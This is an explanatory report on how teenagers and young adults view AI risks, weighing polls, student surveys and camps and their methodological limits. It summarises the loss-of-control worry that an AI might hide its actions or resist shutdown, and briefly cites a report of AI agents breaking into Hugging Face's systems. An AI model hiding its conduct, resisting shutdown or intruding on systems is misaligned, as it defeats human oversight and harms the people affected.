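# Young People and AI Safety: How They Form Views on the Risks of Advanced AI, and How Educators Have Tried to Involve Them

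## What young people are asked about, and what the evidence can show

Since the early 2010s, summer camps, teachers and campaigners have tried to involve teenagers and young adults in work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Polls of young people's views came later, most of them between 2024 and 2026. "Young people" here means teenagers, aged 13 to 17 or 18, and young adults, aged 18 to 29, though some researchers set other limits.

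A young person may feel uneasy about AI in general without considering that it could escape human control or end humanity. Evidence of general unease is therefore weak evidence of concern about these risks, and vice versa.

### The risk in question

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's control over its future. This includes outcomes in which people survive but no longer decide anything important. AI safety is research and policy meant to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, including loss of human control. The field also includes more ordinary engineering. For example, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*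 (2026) has a section on loss-of-control risk and another on how to verify that a system works as specified.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The case for concern is that developers cannot fully predict what behaviour training will produce, so a system may end up with goals that conflict with theirs. It might hide what it is doing or resist shutdown to keep pursuing those goals, and people might fail to stop it if it were capable enough and had access to the right systems. The main reason for doubt is that all of these conditions would have to be met, and sceptics expect that AI will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first.

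The best-known short version of the worry is the extinction statement, which the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), it reads "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ...". The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio (who also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*). According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the preamble said the statement was short because people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a succinct statement might open up discussion. TechTarget reported an objection, repeated since, that society should instead deal with the bias in existing AI systems.

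Pollsters have since asked the public whether they agree with the sentence. It mentions only extinction and gives no estimate of how likely that is.

### Four questions that get mixed up

Reports on young people and AI often conflate four things: how young people feel about AI in daily life, what they fear for their own prospects, how likely they think a catastrophe is, and how much priority they would give to preventing one.

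Nadia, an invented respondent, is 17. She uses a chatbot most evenings to check her chemistry homework, and she likes it. She wants to be an illustrator but expects the work to have disappeared by the time she is 25. When a pollster asks for the chance that AI kills everyone or permanently takes over, she says 3% and adds that she is guessing. She also strongly agrees with the extinction statement, because a 3% chance seems to her large enough to deserve a government's attention.

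Nadia's answers don't contradict one another. But a journalist who had only one of them could quote her accurately and present her as an enthusiast, a worried school-leaver, someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely, or a supporter of urgent action, depending on which one it was.

The most troublesome inference is from agreeing that extinction risk from AI should be a priority to thinking that extinction is likely. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and someone who puts it at 60% can both agree that it should be a priority. Someone who puts it at 30% can disagree, perhaps because they think present harms come first or that nothing can be done. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, avoided this problem by asking separately for a probability, for confidence in that probability (from a pure guess to a firm, unchangeable view)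 and for agreement with the extinction statement. But their probability question told respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so a person who expects governments to step in could give a high probability while believing the overall probability is much lower.

Pollsters often ask about "concern", which fits none of the four neatly. In a 2024 poll reported by TIME, the Center for Youth and AI, a youth-led advocacy group, and the polling company YouGov asked American teenagers whether they were concerned about advanced autonomous AI escaping human control. Someone who thinks this a remote but awful possibility could just as naturally say yes as someone who expects it to happen, so the share who are concerned is not a measure of how many think it likely. To its credit, the poll had separate questions on how important it was for lawmakers to address AI's risks and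 on career planning. An even vaguer question, in YouGov's *AI Uses* (2025), is whether AI's effects on society will be positive or negative. An answer of "very negative" could refer to cheating, unemployment, fake videos or the end of the world.

The concern a survey records also depends on whether the pollster names the risk (prompted concern) or people raise it in their own words (unprompted concern). A teenager who has never thought about runaway AI can still tick a box saying they worry about it.

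### What each kind of study can show

A representative survey, whose respondents resemble the wider population in characteristics such as age, sex and education, can show roughly how many people would give a particular answer to a question, as worded, in the week it was asked. It is the only kind of study here that supports claims about what percentage of teenagers hold a view. It is much worse at showing why they hold that view, or whether they held it before being asked.

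Student surveys are easier to run, but each describes one institution. Kestin and Soares compared their own results with a 2024 Harvard Undergraduate Association survey of 273 undergraduates. Harvard undergraduates are unusual among people their age, and those who answer a survey about AI may differ from their classmates.

Hour-long interviews with twenty teenagers can show where they got an idea, what they mean by "AI taking over", and whether they bring up extinction before the interviewer does. But if eight of the twenty bring it up, researchers can infer almost nothing about the proportion of teenagers nationally who would.

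Before-and-after studies, such as the Harvard study, question the same people before and after a lesson or a talk. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, spoke at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then put counterarguments to him, and the audience answered identical questions before and after the event. About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match the answers of 89 who responded both times. The study can show that these people's answers changed that evening. Without a comparison group, it cannot show how much of the change came from the arguments and how much from the social pressure of having just sat through them, a limit that Kestin and Soares acknowledge. It also has no later measurement, and the speaker is one of its authors.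 It is even weaker evidence about young people in particular, since only four of the 89 were undergraduates.

Randomised experiments solve the comparison problem by randomly assigning participants to either an article or video about AI risk or something unrelated. With enough participants, the groups start out alike on average, so any difference in their later answers beyond what chance would produce comes from the material. These experiments usually don't show whether the effect lasts, or whether it would appear in a classroom with a teacher and classmates.

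Another kind of evidence is programme self-report, in which organisers or funders describe their own work. A typical case is the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC), a two-week camp for high school students. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, recommended renewed support of $560,000 over two years and wrote that it expected the camp to expand the horizons of some students "with extremely high potential". This is good evidence of what the funder hoped for, but it doesn't measure what the students did afterwards. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Teaching Today's AI Students to Be Tomorrow's Ethical Leaders* (2018), the founders invited 30 to 35 mathematically gifted students each summer. Some of those students would probably have gone into AI research without any camp, so a list of successful alumni would not show what difference the camp made.

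This is self-selection, the distortion that arises when people take part in a study because the subject interests them. A larger sample does not remove it, and at SPARC the organisers' choice of students adds to it. The distortion can be very large. Before Soares spoke at Harvard, the median attendee put the probability of existential catastrophe between 40% and 60%. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to nearly the same question was 5%. Kestin and Soares attribute part of the gap to who turns up for a talk with that title, and part to differences in wording, answer format and date.

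### Panels, false answers and small age groups

Most surveys of young people now use online panels, and how people join a panel matters a lot. The organisers of a probability panel choose people by random sampling. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, posts letters to randomly selected home addresses, and nobody can volunteer. People sign themselves up for an opt-in panel, often after seeing an advertisement that promises a reward, and the pollster then weights the answers so that the sample matches the population on known characteristics.

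Opt-in panels attract bogus respondents, who click through surveys as fast as they can for the money and distort the figures for young adults most. In December 2023, a poll by The Economist and YouGov suggested that a fifth of Americans under 30 thought the Holocaust was a myth. The poll was opt-in (Undark, *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science*, 2024). Pew repeated the question word for word on its probability panel and got 3% (Pew Research Center, *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results*, 2024). In an earlier Pew test, 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

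Pew has a stake in this comparison because it runs a probability panel, but that does not easily explain the submarine result. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026), also from Pew, reports a newer test with 11,114 opt-in respondents. It included four questions whose true answer is virtually always no, such as whether the respondent had visited the International Space Station, and 18% said yes to at least one. People who gave their age as 18 to 29 were especially likely to do so. Mercer thinks many of them were probably lying about their age, so some of the "young adults" in an opt-in poll may not be young. Removing everyone who said yes to any of the four questions nearly eliminated the habit of saying yes to everything, but he found no sure remedy for bogus answers in general.

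Respondents who agree with everything inflate poll figures for rare views about AI more than for common ones. Suppose that a share b of the sample agrees with everything and the rest answer honestly. For a true 3% to be reported as 20%, b + (1 − b) × 3% must equal 20%, which makes b about 17.5%. The same share would raise a true 50% to roughly 59%. So an opt-in poll's figure for a widespread feeling, such as general worry about AI, can be roughly right, while its figure for a rare belief, such as near-certainty of extinction, might be mostly noise. Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?* similarly holds that opt-in polls can do well on the opinions of all adults but have produced errors on young adults and on rare behaviours and beliefs.

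Honest respondents cause a milder version of the problem. Pew Research Center warns that people with no opinion tend to agree when asked whether they agree or disagree with a statement, and polls that reuse the extinction statement usually ask about it this way.

YouGov draws its samples from an opt-in panel, as Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson* notes, so the doubt extends to its polls on AI. It is unclear whether the doubt is as strong for the 2024 poll of teenagers, because Pew ran these tests on adults.

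Probability panels also have weaknesses. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Methodology*, report a cumulative response rate of 3% for Pew Research Center's February 2026 survey of adults, which accounts for everyone who declined or dropped out at any stage since recruitment. Weighting can correct for differences in age or education, but not for traits that nobody measured. Teenagers are even harder to reach. For Pew's *How Teens Use and View AI*, pollsters needed permission from parents on a probability panel before contacting their teenagers. They surveyed 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17, with a cumulative response rate of 1.2%.

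Small age groups also have wide margins of error. If chance in drawing the sample were the only source of error, a result would fall within this margin of the true figure 95 times in 100. For a simple random sample and an answer near 50%, the margin in percentage points is about 98 divided by the square root of the number of respondents. Weighting widens it somewhat. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2025) gives ±1.6 points for a full sample of 5,023 adults, ±4.2 for the 761 aged 18 to 29, and ±2.2 for those aged 50 and over. The margin for the gap between the young and old groups is the square root of the sum of their squared margins, or about 4.7 points, so a three-point gap could be due to chance.

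Many polls are much smaller. YouGov's April 2025 survey had 1,100 adults and a stated margin of error of ±3.9 points. If a fifth of the respondents were under 30, the margin for that group would be at least ±6.6 points. These margins also don't account for people who lied about their age.

### From summer camps to opinion polls

Young people first appear in this history as pupils, and only later as campaigners and as a public with opinions worth measuring.

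- 2012: SPARC runs for the first time, as Critch, in *SPARC 2013 curriculum development workshop*, confirms. He was among the AI researchers and safety advocates who created it.
- May 2023: the Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement.
- July 2023: Sneha Revanur, founder of the youth-led group Encode Justice, is the youngest participant at a White House roundtable on AI.
- 2024: the Harvard Undergraduate Association surveys students, and in July and August the Center for Youth and AI and YouGov poll 1,017 teenagers aged 13 to 18.
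- September and October 2025: Pew surveys teenagers and their parents about AI.
- February to June 2026: Pew surveys adults about AI twice, and Kestin and Soares run their study at Harvard in between.

AI capabilities rose fast in the later part of this period. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026) describes how OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Most of the available surveys predate that news. Even the June survey in Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) closed on 28 June, more than two weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

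## Surveys of how teenagers and young adults feel about AI in general

American teenagers are mildly positive about how AI will affect their own lives and split on how it will affect society. American adults under 30 are much more pessimistic, and have become more so since 2022. None of the questions behind these findings mentions extinction or loss of control.

### Teenagers

In autumn 2025, Pew Research Center asked 1,458 American teenagers what effect AI would have over the next 20 years. Thirty-six percent expected a positive effect on themselves and 15% a negative one. For society, 31% expected a positive effect and 26% a negative one, a gap about as large as chance alone could produce in a sample of that size. Roughly a third expected an equal mix of good and bad on each question. Another 17% were unsure about the effect on themselves, and 8% were unsure about the effect on society.

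The teenagers also explained in their own words how they expected AI to affect society. Of the 26% who expected harm, 34% mentioned overreliance or a loss of critical thinking and creativity, and a quarter mentioned jobs. That quarter is only about 6.5% of all teenagers, though some who expected a mixture of good and bad presumably had jobs in mind too.

The share is far higher when the pollster mentions jobs first. In Britebound's *Teens and the AI Future* (2026), 60% agreed that many people will lose existing jobs, and 66% that AI will create new kinds of jobs. Britebound, an American education non-profit that wants schools to teach more about AI, surveyed 3,000 pupils aged 13 to 18 online in October and November 2025. About half (51%) said they were concerned about AI, but 41% agreed that its benefits outweigh its dangers.

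The same survey classed 45% of teenagers as "uncertain" about AI, but this figure isn't directly comparable to the 8% who were unsure in Pew's survey. Britebound sorted teenagers into four groups by their answers to nine agree-or-disagree statements, and those in the "Uncertain" group mostly chose the neutral option. Some of them may have had no opinion, and others may have thought that the good and the bad balance out. Pew counted these two groups separately. Its 8% who were unsure and 34% who expected an equal mix of good and bad for society add up to 42%, so the two surveys probably found a similar share of teenagers who didn't lean either way.

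Another 19% of the pupils were "Ambivalent", meaning that they agreed strongly with both hopeful and gloomy statements. Britebound suggests that this may be a more developed way of thinking, partly because it is so common among teenagers who feel ready for AI (52%, against 7% of those who feel least ready). But a respondent who clicks "agree" on every statement would also be classed as Ambivalent, and would appear confident about their AI skills. This habit could also help explain why seeing upsides and seeing risks had a weak positive correlation across individuals (0.21), where one might have expected a negative one. It's unclear how many respondents answered this way, but I would consider this explanation before Britebound's.

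*What Kids and Families Think About AI Across the EU* (Della Volpe, Arthur and colleagues, 2026) reports more optimism among teenagers in Europe. YouGov surveyed 539 teenagers aged 12 to 17 in Denmark, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain for the report in April 2026, and 59% said AI will help society in the long term, compared with 40% of parents. However, 62% of the teenagers thought AI will make their generation less creative, and 54% thought they might become too dependent on it. The publisher, Common Sense Media, campaigns for stronger protection of children online, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate teenagers' optimism.

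The 59% is nearly twice the American 31%, but the two surveys asked different questions. Of the European parents, 82% chose either "help" or "hurt", whereas only 57% of the American teenagers chose a side. A question that gets more people to choose a side produces more optimists and more pessimists, so the difference between the questions probably explains some of the gap between the continents.

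The four countries also differ widely. Spanish teenagers were the most enthusiastic about AI's long-term effect on society, yet 48% of them worried about their economic future because of AI, compared with 18% in Denmark. With only about 130 teenagers per country, each figure has a margin of error of nearly nine points, but the 30-point gap is well beyond that. The surveys discussed here cover only the United States, Britain and these four countries. Given how much Spain and Denmark differ, there is little basis for guessing what teenagers in Nigeria or Indonesia think.

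### From 2021 to 2026

The longest series covers adults. Since 2021, Pew has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives these percentages for "more concerned than excited":

| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
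|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

In 2023, under-30s were 17 points less likely than people aged 50 to 64 to be mainly concerned about AI. By June 2026 they were eight points more likely, partly because concern among the older group had fallen. Over the whole period, the share of under-30s who were mainly excited fell from 25% to 11%. The margin of error for under-30s is four or five points in a typical year, so the rise in their concern since 2021 is too large to be noise, though the dip in 2024 may be.

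About five twelfths of the under-30s in 2026 were aged 18 to 22, and so were still in their early or mid teens in 2021. If the rest of the group had stayed at 31% mainly concerned, about 89% of these newcomers would have to be mainly concerned for the whole group to reach 55%. That is hard to believe given how mild teenagers' answers were in 2025, so many young adults must have changed their minds.

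Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) shows that feelings about AI also became more negative over a shorter period. It surveyed 1,572 people aged 14 to 29 in February and March 2026, through a probability panel and, for most of the minors, through parents on that panel. Respondents said whether AI made them feel each of five emotions. Excitement had fallen from 36% to 22% since the previous year's survey and hopefulness from 27% to 18%, while anger had risen from 22% to 31%. Anxiety held steady at 42%. Curiosity was the most common feeling, at 49%.

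About half of young people used AI at least weekly in both years, but excitement about it fell by 18 points even among daily users. Daily users were still far more likely to be excited than people who never use it (44% against 4%), though the survey can't show whether use makes people like AI or liking it makes them use it. WPXI's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of, and angry about, artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes Zach Hrynowski, a researcher at Gallup, as saying that the heaviest users were also angrier, but Gallup's own report describes their anger as statistically unchanged. Hrynowski's working theory about the cause is that students near the end of school or college fear AI will take the jobs they trained for.

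The Walton Family Foundation and GSV Ventures, which invests in education technology, sponsored the survey. GSV would presumably have preferred more enthusiastic answers than these, so its interest is a poor explanation for them. That interest could matter more for the recommendations. Gallup concludes that employers and educators should prioritise structured use of AI to build confidence, but the survey did not test whether structured use has that effect.

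*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a two-wave survey of a probability panel by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, found no clear change in young adults' views between early and mid-2026. In February and March, 53% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States over the next ten years, and 9% expected a positive one. In June and July, the figures were 47% and 11%. The age group had only 222 people in the first wave and 213 in the second, so the margin of error was nearly nine points each time and the fall in negative expectations could easily be chance. Most respondents of all ages answered both times, and the average change among them was also too small to distinguish from zero. These results don't contradict the eight-point rise in Pew's series, because much of that rise may have come before February.

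The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about 13 areas across the survey's two waves. In every area, under-30s were more likely than adults in general to expect harm from AI, although some of the gaps were tiny. The widest gap was on the environment, where 67% of under-30s expected harm, compared with 48% of all adults. Most adults (57%) expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research, but only 43% of under-30s did.

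### Jobs, and a generally gloomy generation

Young adults are most consistently negative about AI's effect on work. The autumn 2025 edition of the Harvard Institute of Politics' *Harvard Youth Poll* (2025) surveyed 2,040 Americans aged 18 to 29. Of these, 44% expected AI to take opportunities away from them, 14% expected it to create more, and 23% were unsure. A majority (59%) saw AI as a threat to their job prospects, compared with 48% for outsourcing and 31% for immigration. The partisan gap was small, with 66% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans seeing AI as a threat. Respondents were also more likely to think AI would make work less meaningful (41%) than more meaningful (14%).

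Pew Research Center found that the share of under-30s who thought AI would reduce the number of American jobs over 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in June 2026. *Youth poll* (Talev, 2026) describes a survey of 1,075 Americans aged 18 to 34 in which only 3% said they had lost a job because of AI. Another 24% knew someone affected, and 61% knew nobody whom AI had replaced.

Young people express these worries mainly when a pollster raises the subject. Harvard Institute of Politics' *Survey of Young Americans’ Attitudes toward Politics and Public Service* (2026) asked 2,018 people aged 18 to 29 to name the national issue that concerned them most. The published results list categories as small as 1%, such as housing and unemployment, but not AI. Some of the 11% of answers grouped as "other" may have mentioned it. Respondents could also see AI as a threat and worry about it regularly without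 naming it as their top concern.

Young Americans may also be gloomy about AI because they are gloomy about nearly everything. The next Harvard poll surveyed 2,024 people from 30 September to 7 October 2026. According to The Western Journal's *Young Voters Who Helped Hand Trump White House Are Flocking Back*, only 9% thought the country was heading in the right direction, and for the first time in the series more expected to end up financially worse off than their parents (27%) than better off (25%). *Disillusion runs deep among young Americans* (Boles, 2026) reports that they are also disillusioned about the health of American democracy. AI replacing jobs was one of several leading economic threats in the poll, alongside trade wars and government spending, according to The Daily Beast's *Good News*.

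General pessimism probably explains some, but not all, of the decline in how young people feel about AI. The share who expected to be better off than their parents fell by about five points between autumn 2025 and autumn 2026, while excitement about AI in Gallup's survey fell by 14 points in about a year. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, so this is only a rough indication.

### Why teenagers sound happier than young adults

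In February 2026, Pew put its question about the next 20 years to adults. The answers, in Pew Research Center's *Young adults are more skeptical about AI’s future impact* (2026), make a striking contrast with those of the teenagers a few months earlier:

| Group and question | Positive | Negative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 13–17, effect on themselves | 36% | 15% | 17% |
| Ages 18–29, effect on themselves | 20% | 37% | 12% |
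| Ages 13–17, effect on society | 31% | 26% | 8% |
| Ages 18–29, effect on society | 14% | 48% | 8% |

Both groups were 11 points more likely to expect harm to society than harm to themselves, but the young adults were 22 points more negative on each question.

Wording can't account for much of the 22-point gap, since both surveys asked about a positive or negative effect over 20 years and allowed people to answer "equally" or "not sure". Timing could account for some of it, because the surveys were about four and a half months apart and opinion was becoming more negative. If the eight-point annual rise in under-30s' concern was steady, it would amount to about three points over that time. Even if the whole 14-point fall in excitement that Gallup measured had happened in those months, it would not account for all of the gap.

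That leaves age, or something that comes with it, as an explanation. Most teenagers are at school, where chatbots help with homework, while many young adults are looking for work. But Pew also recruited the teenagers through their parents, on a different panel, and this could have affected the answers. A 14-year-old with a parent nearby may answer more positively than a 24-year-old alone.

The gap looks smaller when ages are compared within one survey, which is a better test. Gallup asked how likely it was that AI designed mainly to complete tasks faster would make learning harder. According to WPXI, 74% of school pupils and 83% of Gen Z adults thought this at least somewhat likely. The margin of error for that nine-point difference is about seven points, so the difference is probably real but modest. The question was rather leading, because it described AI as a shortcut before asking whether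 it would harm learning.

Britebound found that pupils in the last two years of high school held weaker views, both positive and negative, than those in grades 7 and 8, and were more often uncertain. This doesn't fit a steady rise in pessimism with age. People may become more pessimistic around the time they leave school, or today's teenagers may stay more positive than the people now in their twenties. Researchers can't separate these explanations without following the same teenagers into adulthood.

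### Are young adults more negative than their elders?

Pew Research Center's February 2026 survey found that under-30s were the most negative age group about AI's effect on society. Among them, 48% were negative and 14% positive, compared with 38% and 18% of people aged 50 to 64. A YouGov poll for The Economist in May 2026 found nearly the reverse, with 33% of under-30s optimistic about AI's long-term effect on society, compared with 19% of those aged 45 to 64.

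The two polls disagree on whether young people are more hopeful than middle-aged people about AI's effect on society as a whole, but in both, pessimists outnumbered optimists in every age group. In the YouGov poll, young adults were also the age group most worried about AI replacing jobs that they or their families rely on, with 60% at least somewhat worried. But 45% of them thought AI was likely to bring economic gains for everyone, compared with fewer than a third of people aged 45 and over.

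The polls' dates don't explain the difference in their results. Young adults were becoming more concerned between 2025 and 2026, so a later poll should have found fewer optimists among them.

Wording could matter because optimism is partly a mood, whereas expecting a positive effect is closer to a forecast. A 22-year-old might call herself optimistic while expecting a rough 20 years. It could also matter because Pew offered the answer "equally positive and negative". In Pew's survey, 38% of under-30s and 44% of people aged 50 to 64 either chose that answer or were not sure. For wording to explain the difference between 14% and 33% among young adults, half of that 38% would have to call themselves optimistic under the other wording. Among the middle-aged, the difference between 18% and 19% would require almost none of the 44% to do so. It is hard to see why wording would affect one group so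 strongly and the other hardly at all.

YouGov's panel is opt-in, so some of its young adults were probably bogus respondents. If they had all picked the optimistic answer, they would need to make up about 22% of the under-30s to raise the optimistic share from 14% to 33%. That is conceivable, since Pew flagged 18% of opt-in respondents of all ages as bogus in its latest test. But "optimistic or pessimistic" isn't a yes-or-no question, so bogus respondents may have split between the answers. If only half of them picked the optimistic one, they would have to make up more than half of the young sample.

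Neither explanation seems sufficient alone, but the two together might be. Among all adults, the optimistic share (25%) was nine points higher than the positive share in Pew's survey (16%). If wording raised the figure for under-30s by the same nine points, ten points of the gap would remain. Bogus respondents could account for those ten points if they made up about 13% of the under-30s surveyed and all chose the optimistic answer. If chance also contributed to the gap, fewer bogus respondents would be needed. This is a rough calculation, and nobody has tested it by asking both panels both questions.

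British polling found a pattern similar to YouGov's. For King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), the polling company Opinium surveyed 1,000 university students, 1,002 people aged 16 to 29 and 2,000 members of the public in April 2026. Among the students, 43% agreed that AI is positive for humanity, compared with 24% of the public. Male students were more likely to agree than female students (52% against 38%). Among the 16-to-29s, 46% were excited about new job opportunities from AI, compared with 28% of the public, but 56% thought AI would eliminate far more jobs than it creates, almost the same share as among the public.

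The students were also the most likely to expect that AI would destroy jobs fast enough to cause civil unrest (34%, against 22% of the public). But students were more likely to have an opinion of any kind. Only 10% answered "don't know", compared with 31% of the public. Excluding those answers, the figures are 38% and 32%, which halves the gap.

Students are not typical of their age group, and Britain may differ from America. But Opinium's panel is also opt-in, and the type of panel may affect the results. The probability surveys by Pew and the Annenberg Public Policy Center both found that young American adults were more negative than older ones about AI's effect on society or the country. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports a separate poll by Bentley University and Gallup in which nearly half of 18- to 29-year-olds said AI does more harm than good, compared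 with nearly four in ten of all adults. Latina Lista's *The Generation That’s About to Change Everything* (2026) reports that, in the spring Yale Youth Poll, young voters used AI the most and were among the most sceptical of it.

For the United States, then, Pew Research Center's ranking is more likely to be right on this question, but it does not hold for every question. When Pew asked about concern and excitement in June 2026, people aged 65 and over were the most concerned group, at 59% compared with 55% of under-30s, though a difference that small could be due to chance.

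## Surveys about loss of control, superintelligence and extinction

When pollsters ask about specific risks, nearly half of American teenagers say they are concerned about AI escaping human control, and 43% of adults under 30 say they are concerned about AI ending humanity. Very few young people mention either risk unprompted. In 2023, young adults were twice as likely as people aged 65 and over to be concerned about AI ending humanity, but by spring 2026 the two groups gave almost the same answers.

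### Teenagers and loss of control

The best evidence on teenagers is the 2024 poll of 1,017 Americans aged 13 to 18 by YouGov and the Center for Youth and AI. According to TIME, 47% were concerned about advanced autonomous AI escaping human control. More were concerned about AI-generated misinformation (59%) and deepfakes (58%), while fewer than a third were concerned about copyright violations. The 12-point gap between misinformation and loss of control is too large to be due to chance in a sample of this size.

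TIME paraphrases the question, so it is unclear whether the teenagers rated each risk separately or selected the ones that concerned them from a list. People tend to select fewer risks from a list than they would if asked about each one, so the 47% would suggest wider concern if it came from a list.

The Center for Youth and AI and Encode Justice, which helped with the survey questions, both campaign on AI policy, so they had an interest in the poll finding high levels of concern. Sneha Revanur of Encode Justice told TIME that her group would go into future meetings with policymakers "armed with this data". That doesn't show that anyone tilted the questions, and a group set on promoting fear of runaway AI would not have invented results that put misinformation first and loss of control well behind.

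The campaigners' interest matters more for how they and TIME presented another result. Eighty percent of the teenagers said it was extremely or somewhat important for lawmakers to address the risks of AI, compared with 78% for social inequality and 77% for climate change. These differences are too small to support TIME's description of AI as surpassing both issues. The teenagers could also call every issue important without having to choose between them. When later pollsters made adults choose, AI ranked near the bottom.

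### Harvard students and the extinction statement

In April 2024, the Harvard Undergraduate Association invited all Harvard undergraduates to take a survey and offered $10 gift cards to 100 randomly chosen respondents. *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) reports that 326 students replied. As an attention check, one item claimed that the respondent had been abducted by an alien while using AI, then told them which answer to pick. The researchers dropped the 53 students who picked a different answer, leaving 273.

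About 40% of these students agreed or strongly agreed with the extinction statement, which the survey quoted word for word. The other 60% included students who chose "neutral", the midpoint of the five-point scale. Around 40% expected AI to be more capable than humans in almost all regards within 30 years.

The 98 students who had taken a computer science class on AI were more likely to agree with the extinction statement than the 175 who had not. If classes and agreement were unrelated, a gap this large would turn up by chance about once in 200 surveys. But students chose their own classes, and those who already thought AI could be dangerous had an extra reason to study it, so the classes may not have made them more worried. Men were also somewhat more likely than women to agree, though this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. If more men than women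 take AI classes, that could explain some of the gap between the two groups of students.

The 40% is probably a little too high for Harvard as a whole, because computer science students were overrepresented and 36% of respondents had taken an AI class. For example, if 50% of the respondents who had taken a class agreed and 34% of the others did, the overall figure would be about 40%. If only 20% of all Harvard undergraduates had taken such a class, the same rates would give about 37% for the whole college. This correction doesn't account for students of any subject who answered the survey because they were already worried about AI.

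Two of the paper's four authors, Nikola Jurković and Gabriel Wu, had a stake in the subject. They belonged to the AI Safety Student Team, a campus group that collaborated with the association in commissioning the survey. The paper also recommends that Harvard offer more courses on AI's future effects, including its existential risks. However, Hirabayashi and colleagues printed every question in full. They also published a count of students' own answers, which a group intent on advocacy could have left out because it suggests that only a minority worried about extinction.

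### Prompted and unprompted concern

The Harvard survey makes it possible to compare prompted and unprompted concern among the same students. About 109 of the 273 agreed with the extinction statement. The survey also had an optional question, "What are your biggest concerns about generative AI in the future?", and the researchers sorted the answers by hand:

| Main worry | Answers |
|---|---|
| Job loss | 44 |
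| Overreliance | 17 |
| Misinformation | 16 |
| Misuse | 13 |
| Inequality | 11 |
| Extinction | 9 |
| Bias | 3 |
| Miscellaneous | 21 |

Extinction accounts for nine of the 134 answers, or 7%. About twelve times as many students had agreed that preventing it should be a global priority.

The count of nine probably understates how many students worry about extinction. The question was optional and covered only students' biggest concerns about generative AI, meaning systems that produce content such as text and images. Students could take that term to mean today's chatbots, so someone who fears a future superintelligence might write about fake news instead.

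Nine of the 134 answers were about extinction, but fewer students might have raised it without prompting. In the published list of questions, the extinction statement comes before the request for students' own concerns. If the students saw the questions in that order, they had read the word "extinction" only minutes earlier, and the other 125 answers were still about something else.

The contrast among teenagers is larger. In Pew's autumn 2025 survey, about a tenth of the 26% who expected AI to harm society mentioned AI as a threat or its potential for misuse. That is about 3% of all the teenagers, or roughly 40 people, compared with the 47% in the 2024 poll who were concerned about AI escaping control when asked. The 3% includes teenagers who were thinking of criminals using AI rather than AI acting on its own. Teenagers who expected an equal mixture of good and bad might also have raised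 the subject, and if they had done so as often as those who expected harm, the total would have been about 6%.

Those two surveys differ in date, panel and question, so the exact ratio between 47% and 3% means little, but adults' own words suggest the same ordering of worries. In Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), two thirds of Americans did not trust AI to be safe. Their main reasons were that it produces inaccurate information, that bad actors can misuse it, and that it is not under enough control and regulation. The last reason sounds like a complaint about lax oversight, not a fear that nobody will be able to control AI. Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* similarly lists misinformation, the decline of human skills and economic fears among voters' main worries, with economic fears especially common among younger voters.

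The 47% is some evidence that teenagers will listen to a talk on loss of control, but not that half of them already think about it.

### The age gap among adults

YouGov has repeatedly asked American adults how concerned they are "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". YouGov (2023) first asked 20,810 people on 3 April, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The preceding question had mentioned the "profound risks to society and humanity" that technology leaders saw in AI, which may have led more people to say they were concerned.

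After criticism of that poll, YouGov ran a second one a few days later with 1,000 adult citizens. It asked about human extinction in general before mentioning any cause, then asked how likely AI was to end humanity. It did not ask the 10% who answered "impossible" how concerned they were. It also asked about eight other possible causes, from nuclear weapons to an alien invasion. The share who were concerned about AI was again 46%.

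In this second poll, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Later polls with nearly identical wording found no such gap:

| Very or somewhat concerned | April 2023 | March 2025 | March–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 60% | 27% | 43% |
| Ages 65+ | 30% | 35% | 44% |
| All adults | 46% | 37% | 45% |

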